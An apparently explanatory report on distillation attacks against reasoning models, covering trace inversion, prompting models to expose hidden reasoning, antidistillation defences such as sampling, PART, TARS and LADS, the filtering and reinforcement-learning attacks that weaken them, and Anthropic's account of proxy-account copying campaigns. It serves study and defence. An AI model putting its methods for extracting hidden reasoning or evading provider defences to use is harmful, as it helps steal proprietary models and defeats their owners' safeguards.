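Someone who wants to train a model on another model's hidden reasoning may not need to obtain that reasoning. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write a plausible reasoning trace from the question, the answer and the reasoning summary, if the API provides one. They call this trace inversion. Trace inversion does not use the encrypted blocks described in the last section, so providers' stricter checks on those blocks do not affect it.

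### How trace inversion works

The attacker needs an open reasoning model whose traces he can read, called the surrogate. It can be much weaker than the target. The attack has three stages:

1. He puts 10,000 questions to the surrogate and keeps its traces and answers. Another model condenses each trace into a summary in the target's style. He then trains an inversion model to write the trace when given the question, the summary and the answer.
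2. He puts 10,000 different questions to the target and collects its answers and summaries. The inversion model writes a trace for each one.
3. He trains a student to respond to each question with the synthetic trace followed by the target's answer.

In the first stage, training adjusts the inversion model to increase

p(trace | question, summary, answer),

the probability it gives to the surrogate's real trace. If the target returns no summaries, the attacker trains the inversion model without them.

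Zhang and colleagues took their questions from OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection covering mathematics, science, programming and logic. They built their inversion model from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. OpenAI has not published how it writes its summaries, so they imitated those GPT-5.4 mini returned. The imitations had a median length of 537 tokens, against 592 for the originals, and about 97% of each set were in the first person.

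One example describes a platoon that has two soldiers left over when divided into groups of 7 or of 12, and asks how many more soldiers would make it divide evenly both ways. The target's answer is 82, because the platoon's size is always two more than a multiple of 84. The inversion model's trace reaches the same answer, then checks it on platoons of 2, 86 and 170 soldiers. Neither the summary nor the answer mentions these checks. The inversion model added them because its training traces contained similar ones, and they are useful to a student whether or not the target made them.

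### Comparison with real traces

DeepSeek's R1 shows its reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues could use it as a target and compare the synthetic traces with the real ones. Their surrogate for the realistic attack was R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. They also used R1 as its own surrogate to find the best result they could expect.

| Source of the traces | Average length in tokens | Token overlap with R1 | Overlap in the same order |
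|---|---|---|---|
| R1 itself | 6,131 | – | – |
| Qwen without inversion training, with summaries | 979 | 35.4 | 17.6 |
| Inversion model trained on R1-Distill, with summaries | 4,972 | 52.8 | 24.8 |
| Inversion model trained on R1-Distill, no summaries | 5,434 | 49.0 | 21.7 |
| Inversion model trained on R1, with summaries | 5,767 | 64.4 | 29.2 |

Both overlap scores run from 0 to 100. The first ignores the order of the tokens. The second, called ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, "5 plus 7 plus 8 is 20" has seven words, and all of them appear in that order in the nine words of "5 plus 7 is 12 plus 8 is 20", so the score is 100 × 2 × 7 / (7 + 9) = 87.5.

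With the weak surrogate, the synthetic traces were 81% to 89% as long as R1's and shared about half of their vocabulary. Some of this overlap is expected because any two attempts at a problem repeat its names and numbers, and R1-Distill had already learned R1's writing style. The overlap in word order is much lower, even when the inversion model was trained on R1's own traces. The synthetic traces therefore resemble R1's in length and style but don't reproduce its text.

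### What the students gained

Zhang and colleagues then attacked GPT-5.4 mini and trained two student models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the students on MATH500 (competition mathematics), JEEBench (exam questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming contests). The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen and then Llama.

| Training material | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
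|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 / 42.1 | 28.3 / 16.6 | 28.9 / 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 / 13.0 | 27.6 / 6.3 | 0.8 / 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8 / 16.4 | 1.6 / 5.5 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| R1-Distill's own traces | 63.2 / 48.8 | 19.7 / 11.3 | 22.9 / 9.1 |
| Synthetic traces, R1-Distill as surrogate | 73.2 / 48.3 | 31.6 / 16.8 | 25.6 / 10.2 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 / 59.6 | 43.7 / 23.8 | 33.2 / 9.8 |
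| Synthetic traces, R1 as surrogate | 76.0 / 52.4 | 43.7 / 19.9 | 28.9 / 10.0 |

The paper highlights two comparisons. Llama scored 52.4% on MATH500 after training on synthetic traces but only 16.4% after training on summaries and answers. Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench with synthetic traces, compared with 19.7% with the surrogate's own traces. In both comparisons, however, the training that produced the lower score had made the student worse. Compared with the untrained students, synthetic traces improved Llama's score by 10.3 points and Qwen's by 3.3.

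Llama's 52.4% also depended on having R1 as the surrogate. R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, scoring 87.1% on JEEBench to GPT-5.4 mini's 85.1%, and anyone can download it. Training Llama directly on R1's traces gave 59.6%, so an attacker who had R1 would have done better to train on its traces than to target GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues expect inversion to be most useful when the target is much stronger than any surrogate the attacker can get. With the weak surrogate, the gains from GPT-5.4 mini were small, and both students got worse at programming.

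The attack on R1 with the weak surrogate is better evidence that the method works. Training on the synthetic traces raised Qwen's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 36.3%, about half the gain from R1's real traces, which raised it to 43.7%. Llama rose from 16.6% to 24.2%, slightly more than with the real traces. These gains depended on the summaries. Without them, Qwen reached only 29.7% and Llama 16.3%, about the same as with no training. Zhang and colleagues describe inversion without summaries as still effective, but they are comparing it with training on answers or on the surrogate's traces. A provider whose model is much stronger than the attacker's surrogate might therefore gain some protection by withholding summaries as well, though its customers would lose their only account of the model's reasoning.

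Sending 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28, so the attack is cheap enough to repeat on a larger scale. With R1 as the surrogate, Qwen's score on MATH500 rose from 67.0% with 5,000 queries to 80.8% with 15,000. Qwen scored higher than 67.0% before training, so a small attack can make the attacker's model worse.

### Useful traces and true traces

In some tests the synthetic traces were better training material than the real ones. When R1 was both surrogate and target, Qwen reached 74.4% on MATH500 after training on synthetic traces and 72.2% after training on R1's real traces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that R1's traces contain many dead ends, while an inversion model, which is given the answer, reasons to it more directly. In their example, R1 tries and abandons several ways of proving an inequality, and the synthetic trace moves more quickly to a substitution that works.

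A provider can therefore keep all of its model's reasoning secret and still fail to prevent the copying that the secrecy was meant to stop. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how closely the synthetic traces match GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues say this makes no practical difference to someone training a student model. The closeness of the match does matter for the other reasons to hide reasoning. If a model's trace contains a customer's password that appears in neither the answer nor the summary, an inversion model cannot recover it. A researcher who wants to know how a model reached its answer would also learn little from a trace that another model made up.

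A trace written from the answer also has a weakness as training material, because an inversion model always sees the target's answer and may justify the target's mistakes. *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of √((x − 1)²) = 2. If the target answers x = 3, a model asked to explain that answer can substitute 3, find that it works and stop, without noticing that x = −1 works too. Yu and colleagues also cite experiments by Lee and colleagues in which reasoning written to justify a known answer harmed student models, even after the researchers had removed examples with wrong final answers.

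### Other subjects, targets and students

Zhang and colleagues found little benefit for programming. Llama's score on LiveCodeBench fell even when they trained it on R1's real traces. They attribute the drop to a mathematical style of reasoning and to differences in format. When they replaced the traces for programming questions with bare answers, Llama's score on HumanEval+, a test of writing short functions, rose from 20.7% to 51.2%.

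Two other teams have since run trace inversion, with conflicting results on code. Yu and colleagues targeted two recent open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and used the same two kinds of student. Every student improved on every test. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the target, Qwen's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 29.1% to 39.5% and Llama's from 10.9% to 16.7%.

*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-14B as the target, and the Qwen student's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 15.8% to 2.6%. Its score on the mathematics questions in JEEBench fell from 32.2% to 23.9%, but its score on the 2025 AIME, a short and difficult mathematics competition, rose from 2.2% to 20.0%. The method can help with code, but not reliably. The targets and training set-ups differed, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

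Yu and colleagues also tested a simpler method that needs no inversion model. They asked the target for a short solution, then asked it in separate queries to derive and check each step, and joined the replies into one long solution. Student models trained on these solutions scored higher than those trained by trace inversion in 15 of 16 comparisons, though often by less than two points. A provider would find this method hard to prevent, because customers have good reasons to ask a model to explain a step.

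The newest commercial models have had much less testing. In *RECAST*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of extracting reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5 through one chat interface, including replaying encrypted blocks. None returned any reasoning, but another model could still write a plausible trace from Claude's answer alone. They describe this trace as a proxy for the hidden reasoning. They tried each extraction method on only one or two questions and reported no results for student models, so the experiment shows only that reconstruction remains possible when an interface returns nothing but answers.

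All the trace inversion experiments used students with seven or eight billion parameters that had not been built as reasoning models. A company trying to catch up with a leading developer would probably start with a much larger model that already reasons well. Much of what the small students gained may have come from learning to work step by step, and the larger model would have less of that to learn. The company could also use the larger model as a strong surrogate, and the results with R1 suggest that its own traces might then teach a student as much as synthetic ones.

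### Inducing a model to write out its reasoning

Lu and colleagues mainly studied a different approach, prompting the target to write out its reasoning in the visible answer. A model that does this may be copying its hidden trace or solving the problem again. To tell these apart, they worked mostly with open models, whose hidden traces they could record. For each question, they kept the hidden trace from an ordinary run, the hidden trace produced under their method, and the text the model exposed to the user. They measured how much these texts overlapped using ROUGE-L. The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B, on the same 0 to 100 scale as before.

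| Texts compared | Model simply asked to repeat its reasoning | With their method |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed text and hidden trace from the same run | 14.1 | 61.8 |
| Exposed text and hidden trace from an ordinary run | 16.9 | 32.2 |
| Hidden traces from the two runs | 39.7 | 33.7 |

The top row suggests that the method made the model expose text much closer to its hidden reasoning. In the bottom row, which measures whether the method changed the reasoning itself, the overlap fell slightly. The middle row is the relevant one for someone who wants the reasoning behind a normal answer. Its score of 32.2 is not far above the 29.2 that the best inversion model reached against R1, although the two experiments used different targets.

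A high overlap within one run may only mean that a model tends to solve the same problem in similar words each time. Lu and colleagues tested this by running each question several times and comparing each exposed text with the hidden traces from all the runs. If the model were copying, the exposed text should be much closer to the trace from its own run. For Qwen3-14B, the average overlap was 19.7 with the trace from the same run and 18.1 with traces from other runs. A measure that compares steps instead of wording gave a similarly small difference, 68.6 against 65.7. Results for Qwen3-32B were similar.

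In these runs, the exposed text mostly reflected how the model usually solves the problem, and only slightly the hidden reasoning it had just produced. The same-run overlap of 19.7 is also far below the 61.8 in the table for the same model and measure, and the paper does not explain the difference. The evidence that the method exposes a particular hidden trace is therefore weaker than the table suggests.

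The exposed text was still useful for training. The next table gives the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-7B student trained on different kinds of output from Qwen3-14B.

| Training material | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | JEEBench mathematics | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 2.2 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Answers only | 25.5 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 17.6 |
| Summaries of the reasoning | 69.3 | 8.9 | 25.7 | 18.3 |
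| Exposed text with correct answers | 75.8 | 13.3 | 35.2 | 19.0 |
| Real hidden traces | 70.3 | 13.3 | 48.5 | 14.7 |

The exposed text did better than the real traces on MATH500 and LiveCodeBench but much worse on JEEBench. Part of its advantage may come from filtering, since the exposed examples in this row all had correct answers. Without that filter, the student still improved on all four tests. Outside mathematics and programming, exposed text had a smaller advantage over answers alone. On StrategyQA, a test of everyday reasoning, students scored 72.9% with exposed text and 71.6% with answers alone.

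An appendix reports a test on a commercial model, though the main text says the team did not train students on output from closed models. After a larger student, Qwen2.5-32B, trained on text that Gemini 3.5 Flash had exposed, its score rose from 77.9% to 81.9% on MATH500 and from 41.0% to 56.6% on the mathematics questions in JEEBench, but only from 30.1% to 31.5% on LiveCodeBench. This is the only evidence here from a student with more than eight billion parameters. The researchers could not compare the exposed text with Gemini's hidden traces.

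Some models exposed much more of their reasoning than others. Qwen3-235B, a much larger relative of Qwen3-14B, scored only 18.8 for overlap within a run. Training Qwen3-14B to resist the method cut the share of its replies that had the expected format from 78.2% to 50.0%, and reduced the overlap with the hidden trace by about two thirds. Two simpler defences did little. This training might keep a close copy of the hidden trace from getting out, but an attacker could still train a student model on whatever explanations the model gives.

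Later work produced better evidence that models can reveal their actual traces. In *EchoCoT*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly word-for-word traces from open models in up to 66.4% of cases. They also recovered texts from five Gemini and Claude models, many of them close to the length the provider reported. They could check these texts only against the reported lengths and the providers' summaries.

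## Rewriting visible reasoning so that it trains copies badly

Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to check, and copiers can still train on substitutes for it. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to show reasoning that people can read but that is poor training material. They call this antidistillation. Most of their methods change the reasoning text. One instead leaves each user's text unchanged and reduces the variety among the texts that different accounts receive.

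### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed changing how the teacher chooses its tokens. At many points in a trace, a model could continue in several ways and still reach the right answer. The method favours the continuations that would do most harm to a student trained on them. The provider doesn't know which student an attacker will use, so it estimates the harm on a small stand-in model of its own.

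The provider could find harmful tokens by training the stand-in briefly on each candidate and testing it again, but with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this would take 150,000 rounds of training and testing for every token the teacher writes. Savani and colleagues use a shortcut, which is easiest to see in a stand-in with a single weight. Let *a* be how fast a candidate token's log-probability rises as the weight increases, and *b* how fast the stand-in's error on some test problems rises. Training on the token moves the weight by a small multiple of *a*, which changes the error by the same multiple of *a* × *b*. Moving the weight by a small multiple of *b* instead changes the token's log-probability by that multiple of *a* × *b*, so a single move gives the product for every candidate token at once.

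The full method has four steps:

1. The provider calculates the gradient *g*, which lists how fast the stand-in's error rises with each of its weights. It does this only once.
2. It adds *εg* to the stand-in's weights, where *ε* is a very small number. This makes a second copy that is slightly worse at the test problems.
3. Before the teacher chooses a token, both copies calculate a probability for every candidate *x*. If the stand-in gives *x* the probability q(x) and the worse copy gives it q′(x), the estimated harm is Δ(x) = [log q′(x) − log q(x)] / ε.
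4. The provider draws the next token with a probability proportional to exp(log p(x) / τ + λ·Δ(x)), where p(x) is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Δ is positive when the worse copy assigns a token a higher probability than the stand-in does, because training on that token would make a student more like the worse copy.

Suppose the teacher has written "Half of 100 is" and can continue with "50" or with "let", as in "let me calculate". The table uses invented probabilities and a temperature of 1.

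| | "50" | "let" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 70% | 30% |
| Stand-in's log-probability | −0.4055 | −1.0986 |
| Worse copy's log-probability | −0.4056 | −1.0984 |
| Δ, with ε = 0.0001 | −1 | +2 |
| New probability, λ = 0.1 | 63% | 37% |
| New probability, λ = 0.3 | 49% | 51% |
| New probability, λ = 1 | 10% | 90% |

For λ = 0.3, the formula gives 0.7 × e^(−0.3) = 0.519 for "50" and 0.3 × e^(0.6) = 0.547 for "let", which rescale to 49% and 51%.

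Savani and colleagues protected a teacher model, a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters. They used Qwen2.5-3B as the stand-in and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, so the defence had to work on a student of a different design from the stand-in. It could make the student less accurate than it was before training while the teacher still answered 70% of questions correctly. Raising the temperature, which makes the text more random, had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

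An accuracy of 70% is still a large drop from the roughly 89% that the same teacher normally gets on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. The traces also become less readable. At a setting where the teacher scored 82.0%, a trace about a girl saving for a wallet is readable apart from a few slips. At a setting where it scored 70.8%, a trace about a painter's sales contains "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber" and a refusal to do the calculation. After that trace, the teacher solves the problem step by step and gets the right answer, $1,200. An attacker could discard the trace and train on that solution.

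### Editing the trace afterwards

Three later methods let the teacher finish before changing anything, so that the changes can't lead it astray.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes PART, a method that first removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait" from reasoning traces. A student model learns most from tokens it did not expect. If there are only two possible tokens, training on one the student gave a probability of 10% changes its scores nine times as much as training on one it gave 90%. Students keep assigning self-talk a low probability throughout training, so Ding and colleagues argue that it has a large influence on what they learn, though it contains little information about the problem. PART also moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the working behind it. People can read a lemma before its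 proof, but a student trained on such traces has to state results before working them out.

In one example, the original trace begins "Okay, let's see" and works through whether three people with radios can reach each other. PART's version states the goal first, then describes the set-up in impersonal sentences. GPT-4o wrote the first rewrites, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to imitate them. Running this small model adds about 4% to the computation of a model like DeepSeek-R1.

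*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to rewrite the reasoning traces. In the best version, a language model wrote instructions for the rewriter, then improved them based on how badly stand-in student models performed after training on the rewritten traces. The researchers also tried using gradients to pick replacement tokens, but this took more computation and reduced the students' performance less.

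*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) describes TARS, a method that deletes the sentences that most influence the rest of the trace. Some parts of a model's attention layers repeatedly focus on a few earlier sentences, which researchers call thought anchors. TARS scores each sentence by how much of this attention it receives and sorts the sentences by purpose. It first deletes sentences that deal with uncertainty, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", then plans and self-checks. It never deletes the problem statement or the final answer. The provider sets the method's strength by choosing how many sentences to delete.

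| Method | Teacher's accuracy | Students' accuracy | What readers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | Falls from about 89% to 70% at a strong setting | Below their level before training | Nonsense in some traces |
| PART | Unchanged | 49.8% instead of 60.8% for a student with 14 billion parameters, averaged over four tests | Most of the content, in a different order |
| Trace rewriting | Rises by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH | Below 20% on both tests | Another model's version |
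| TARS | Unchanged, at 54.7% on MATH | Falls further as TARS deletes more | Missing steps, especially doubts and checks |

Ding and colleagues' results don't include untrained students, so they show that PART reduces what a student gains, but not whether the student still gains anything. An attacker could also offset the loss by using a bigger student. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on PART's traces averaged 63.7%, more than the 14-billion-parameter student trained on the original traces. Collecting more data helped less, since students trained on many rewritten traces still did worse than students trained on fewer originals.

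Trace rewriting raised the teacher's accuracy because the rewriter corrected mistakes in the original traces. The rewriter had about 120 billion parameters, while the teacher had seven billion. A company protecting its strongest model would have no stronger one to correct it. An attacker would also have little reason to copy the teacher in this experiment, since anyone can download the rewriter.

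Ma and colleagues used the same technique to mark traces so that an owner could recognise a copy, though not prevent one. They planted a secret association between two phrases in 10% of the traces, then checked whether a suspected copy answered the first phrase with the second. With 20 test queries, they detected at least 99% of copies and wrongly flagged at most 2% of models.

TARS is meant to be hard to notice, and Hartman and colleagues measured how visible its changes are. A language model graded the traces for coherence, fluency and completeness, and the original MATH traces averaged 4.62. The score fell to 4.34 after five deletions and 2.56 after 30. On GSM8K, where solutions are shorter, ten deletions lowered the score from 4.89 to 3.12. Mild antidistillation sampling scored 4.44 on MATH, slightly better than TARS with five deletions, and lowered the teacher's accuracy by less than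 a point. TARS also raised the text's perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a language model predicts it, to between 1.2 and 2.8 times that of the original on MATH. For antidistillation sampling, the ratio was never above 1.1, so an attacker who filters by perplexity would find TARS easier to detect.

Hartman and colleagues' comparison on GSM8K may also be unfair to antidistillation sampling. They report that it reduced the teacher's accuracy to 26.5% at λ = 0.11. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports a teacher accuracy of at least 70% at λ = 0.107 with the same teacher and stand-in, so the two groups must have implemented the method differently.

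### Lossless sampling against pooled accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposed LADS, a defense against an attacker who spreads his queries over many accounts. LADS leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but changes the random numbers used to draw from them.

A model's answer depends on the prompt and on these random numbers, which are normally fresh for every request. LADS sorts queries by meaning into many narrow topics. It then calculates the random numbers from a secret key, the topic, and how many queries on that topic the account has already sent. Every account's first query on a topic therefore gets the same random numbers, every account's second query gets a different shared set, and so on.

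Suppose an answer is one die roll, and for some topic the key produces 4, 1 and 6, in that order. A user who asks three times gets 4, 1 and 6, which are as good as three ordinary rolls. Someone who asks once from each of three accounts gets 4 every time. If those three queries are worded differently but on the same topic, the answers may differ, though they still depend on the same random numbers.

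For a user with one account, each possible answer is as likely, and his answers are as independent of each other, as before. This assumes that no one without the key can tell the numbers from truly random ones. The provider also has to keep a count for each topic an account has asked about.

With LADS, an attacker who pools accounts gets less varied answers than with ordinary sampling. Diao and colleagues first analyse a model that takes no prompts. An attacker with K accounts collects T answers from each, but every account receives the same T answers. The analysis bounds the gap between a student's error on new examples and its error on its training examples. With ordinary sampling, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT), but with LADS it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. With 50 accounts and 20,000 queries from each, a million answers give the student no more information than 20,000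 would, and the bound is about seven times as high as with ordinary sampling.

For a model with prompts, the main part of the limit is proportional to 1/√(NT), where N is the number of topics the attacker's queries fall into. A further part grows with the distance between queries on the same topic. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The attacker wants a particular skill, so his queries fall into only a few of the topics.
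- Each topic has a centre, and LADS assigns every query to the nearest one.
- A small change in the query can change the model's answer only slightly.
- The student's error on an example has a maximum, and it changes only slightly when the query or the answer does.

The third assumption is doubtful for text, because rewording a question can change the first token of the answer and then everything after it. The theorem also gives only upper limits, so a higher limit doesn't prove a copy will be worse. Diao and colleagues reply that limits of this kind are known to be close to the true values.

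The theorem predicts a disadvantage for the attacker only if N is much smaller than K. The team's image experiment does not meet this condition. It simulated 50 accounts and grouped 1,000 kinds of image into 250 topics. LADS still made the copy worse, probably because each account spread its queries over all the topics. Each account would then send about 80 queries per topic, so all 50 would share about 20,000 sets of random numbers. LADS can therefore harm a copy more than the theorem implies.

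In that experiment, small image generators learned from a million images made by a larger one. The researchers scored each copy by how much its images differed statistically from real photographs, so lower is better. The copy scored 8.5 with ordinary sampling and 29.8 with LADS at full strength, but only 9.2 when 70% of the randomness was shared and LADS put 70% of the queries in the right topic.

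For text, the teacher was Qwen3.5-397B. It answered each question in ten different wordings, and wordings that LADS assigned to the same topic shared random numbers 70% of the time. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent.

| Student and test | Before training | Ordinary sampling | LADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
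| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

With LADS, the students gained 56% to 81% as much as they did with ordinary sampling. The paper's text gives smaller gains on GSM8K than its table, but the table's figures are consistent with each other. The researchers turned off the teacher's thinking mode, so the students learned from ordinary answers instead of long reasoning traces.

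An attacker who knows about LADS can avoid much of its effect by giving each account its own subject. If one account asks all the geometry questions and another all the algebra, few of their queries share a topic, and each account's own answers are independent. Diao and colleagues mention this attack and the opposite one, rewording similar queries so that they fall into different topics. They say the topics would be difficult to work out but acknowledge that this is not a guarantee. An attacker could probably divide the questions by subject without knowing the exact boundaries between topics.

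LADS also needs the server to get nearly the same probabilities each time it repeats a calculation, because a small difference can change a token and everything after it. Finlayson and colleagues saw differences when they repeated queries to OpenAI's API, and differences like these would weaken the link between accounts.

### Attackers who filter, regenerate or keep training

Libon and colleagues point out that developers mostly tested these defences against an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the unedited answer. A real attacker can edit the answers before training, or ask a question several times and keep the best reply. Extra queries are often easier to get than new questions good enough to train on.

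They repeated Savani and colleagues' experiment on about 5,200 GSM8K questions, using settings that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy. Before training the student, they deleted repeated passages from the traces. This raised the student's accuracy well above the figures reported for the defence, and it required no extra queries or knowledge of how the defence works. They chose this attack to show how much the result depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, and a determined attacker could probably do better.

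Hartman and colleagues also found antidistillation sampling easy to filter. In their tests, its traces contained about 600 repeated tokens on average, and about 59% of each trace had no meaningful content. They tried an attacker who asks each question four times and keeps the longest reply, with and without a filter for repetition. Both versions helped students trained on antidistillation sampling. Asking again did not help students trained on TARS's traces and sometimes made them worse, presumably because all four replies have had their most influential sentences removed. An attacker could more directly have another model fill in the missing steps, much as trace inversion does.

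Ma and colleagues tested their method against paraphrasing, using Parrot, a program from 2021. Paraphrasing made the students worse, and Ma and colleagues suggest this is because it further damaged the structure of the reasoning. The result is weak evidence of how the method would fare against an attacker who has a modern language model check each step and rewrite the solution. Ma and colleagues also found that students got worse when training gave more weight to the most informative steps. By contrast, Libon and colleagues cite work by Allouah and colleagues in which antidistillation defences were much less effective against an adaptive student, which gave more weight to the traces it could learn most from.

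A more serious problem for these defences is that an attacker can train a model on the traces and then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and is trained to make the attempts that reach the right answer more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on traces from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters. The traces were protected by antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%.

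Right after distillation, students trained on protected traces did worse than a student trained on normal ones, so the defence seemed to work. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up. They also did better than a model that had reinforcement learning but no traces, so even the protected traces had helped. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher itself performed very badly. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss of accuracy would probably be too much for a commercial service.

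Their explanation is that distillation increases the number of problems a student can solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them reliably. A trace can therefore be useful even if the student still makes many mistakes after distillation. The experiments covered only mathematics, and no student that went through both distillation and reinforcement learning had more than three billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ for a large company's model.

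Javaheri et al. and Libon et al. attacked antidistillation sampling but did not test PART, trace rewriting, TARS or LADS. Reinforcement learning may also undo much of the damage from PART, since students trained on PART's traces still solved many of the problems. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning would help students whose accuracy fell below 20% because of trace rewriting.

An attacker could also ignore the traces and use only the final answers, which PART and TARS leave unchanged. In ordinary distillation, training on answers alone made Zhang and colleagues' student models worse. Answers are more useful in reinforcement learning, where the attacker needs correct ones to grade the student's attempts. The attacker could also use trace inversion to generate new reasoning for the answers.

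### Whether altered reasoning misleads people

Users read a trace to see how a model reached its answer, and auditors read it to look for mistakes or signs of bad behaviour. If the provider alters the trace without telling them, they may draw the wrong conclusions.

Antidistillation sampling at least shows the text the model actually used, because the altered tokens become part of the trace and the model conditions on them as it continues. But the trace may be hard to follow. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes cases where the model gives the right answer after incoherent reasoning, which it calls "anti-distillation hacking". It argues that such traces also make the model less useful to honest users, and proposes a variant that aims to keep the reasoning fluent.

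The three editing methods show readers a trace that the model never wrote. Ding and colleagues reply that PART keeps the information people need. They found that 91% of the pieces of the original traces had a close match in PART's versions, compared with 18% in summaries. They also surveyed 31 people, who made 124 comparisons. Most thought PART's versions were about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to summaries. But the survey measured how informative people found the text, not whether it gave a true picture of the model's reasoning. Moving a conclusion before its working can make it look as if the model knew the result from the start, and removing "Wait" and "Hmm" hides where the model hesitated.

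Hartman and colleagues defend TARS on similar grounds. They say that the sentences it removes first add no facts or calculations, and that summaries can invent details or hide important steps. But the sentences TARS removes first are those in which a model admits a mistake, expresses doubt or checks its work, and an auditor would particularly want to see them. Javaheri and colleagues argue that leaving out steps harms honest users as well as copiers, since a researcher and an attacker may ask for the same proof. They expect customers to prefer a competitor's model that is less protected but easier to use.

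Ma and colleagues require their rewriter to preserve the quality and meaning of the trace, but it also corrects the teacher's errors. A customer may then get a better answer, while someone checking the teacher would see sound reasoning where the teacher had made a mistake.

Ma et al. and Hartman et al. both want the changes to be hard to detect so that copiers can't filter them out, but this means readers can't detect them either. A summary carries less information, but readers know it is a summary. A provider could label its traces as edited, and copiers would still have to undo the edits. It could also give auditors the original traces.

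LADS avoids the problem for someone with a single account, since it doesn't edit the text. It could still mislead researchers who send similar questions from several accounts, because the model's answers would seem less varied than they are. Diao and colleagues recommend giving these researchers separate access without the shared random numbers.

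## The copying campaigns against Claude and Anthropic's defences

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. On 12 October Anthropic announced that new defences had cut distillers' data collection by around 90% to 99%. All these figures come from Anthropic's own records.

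### The three campaigns

| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | What the prompts were after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading, answers on politically sensitive subjects |

DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, but its 150,000 exchanges were still 15 times the number of questions that Zhang and colleagues put to GPT-5.4 mini in their trace inversion experiment. Its prompts also asked for unusually useful material. Some told Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Claude's reply to such a prompt is new reasoning written to fit an answer, like the output of an inversion model, rather than its hidden reasoning trace.

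In other prompts, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A company can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that its model learns from Claude's judgement without seeing Claude's own solutions. Hiding or rewriting reasoning traces doesn't prevent this. DeepSeek also asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these versions to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

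Moonshot first collected examples of Claude doing tasks, and later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Anthropic describes no attempt by any of the three companies to recover Claude's weights.

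### Proxy networks and the grounds for attribution

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services, which resell access to American models. These services run large networks of fraudulent accounts across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that offer Claude. When Anthropic bans one account, the service opens another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying requests with requests from unrelated customers.

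The 16 million exchanges came from 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, which a programmer with a coding agent could easily reach. But activity varied widely between accounts. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 each.

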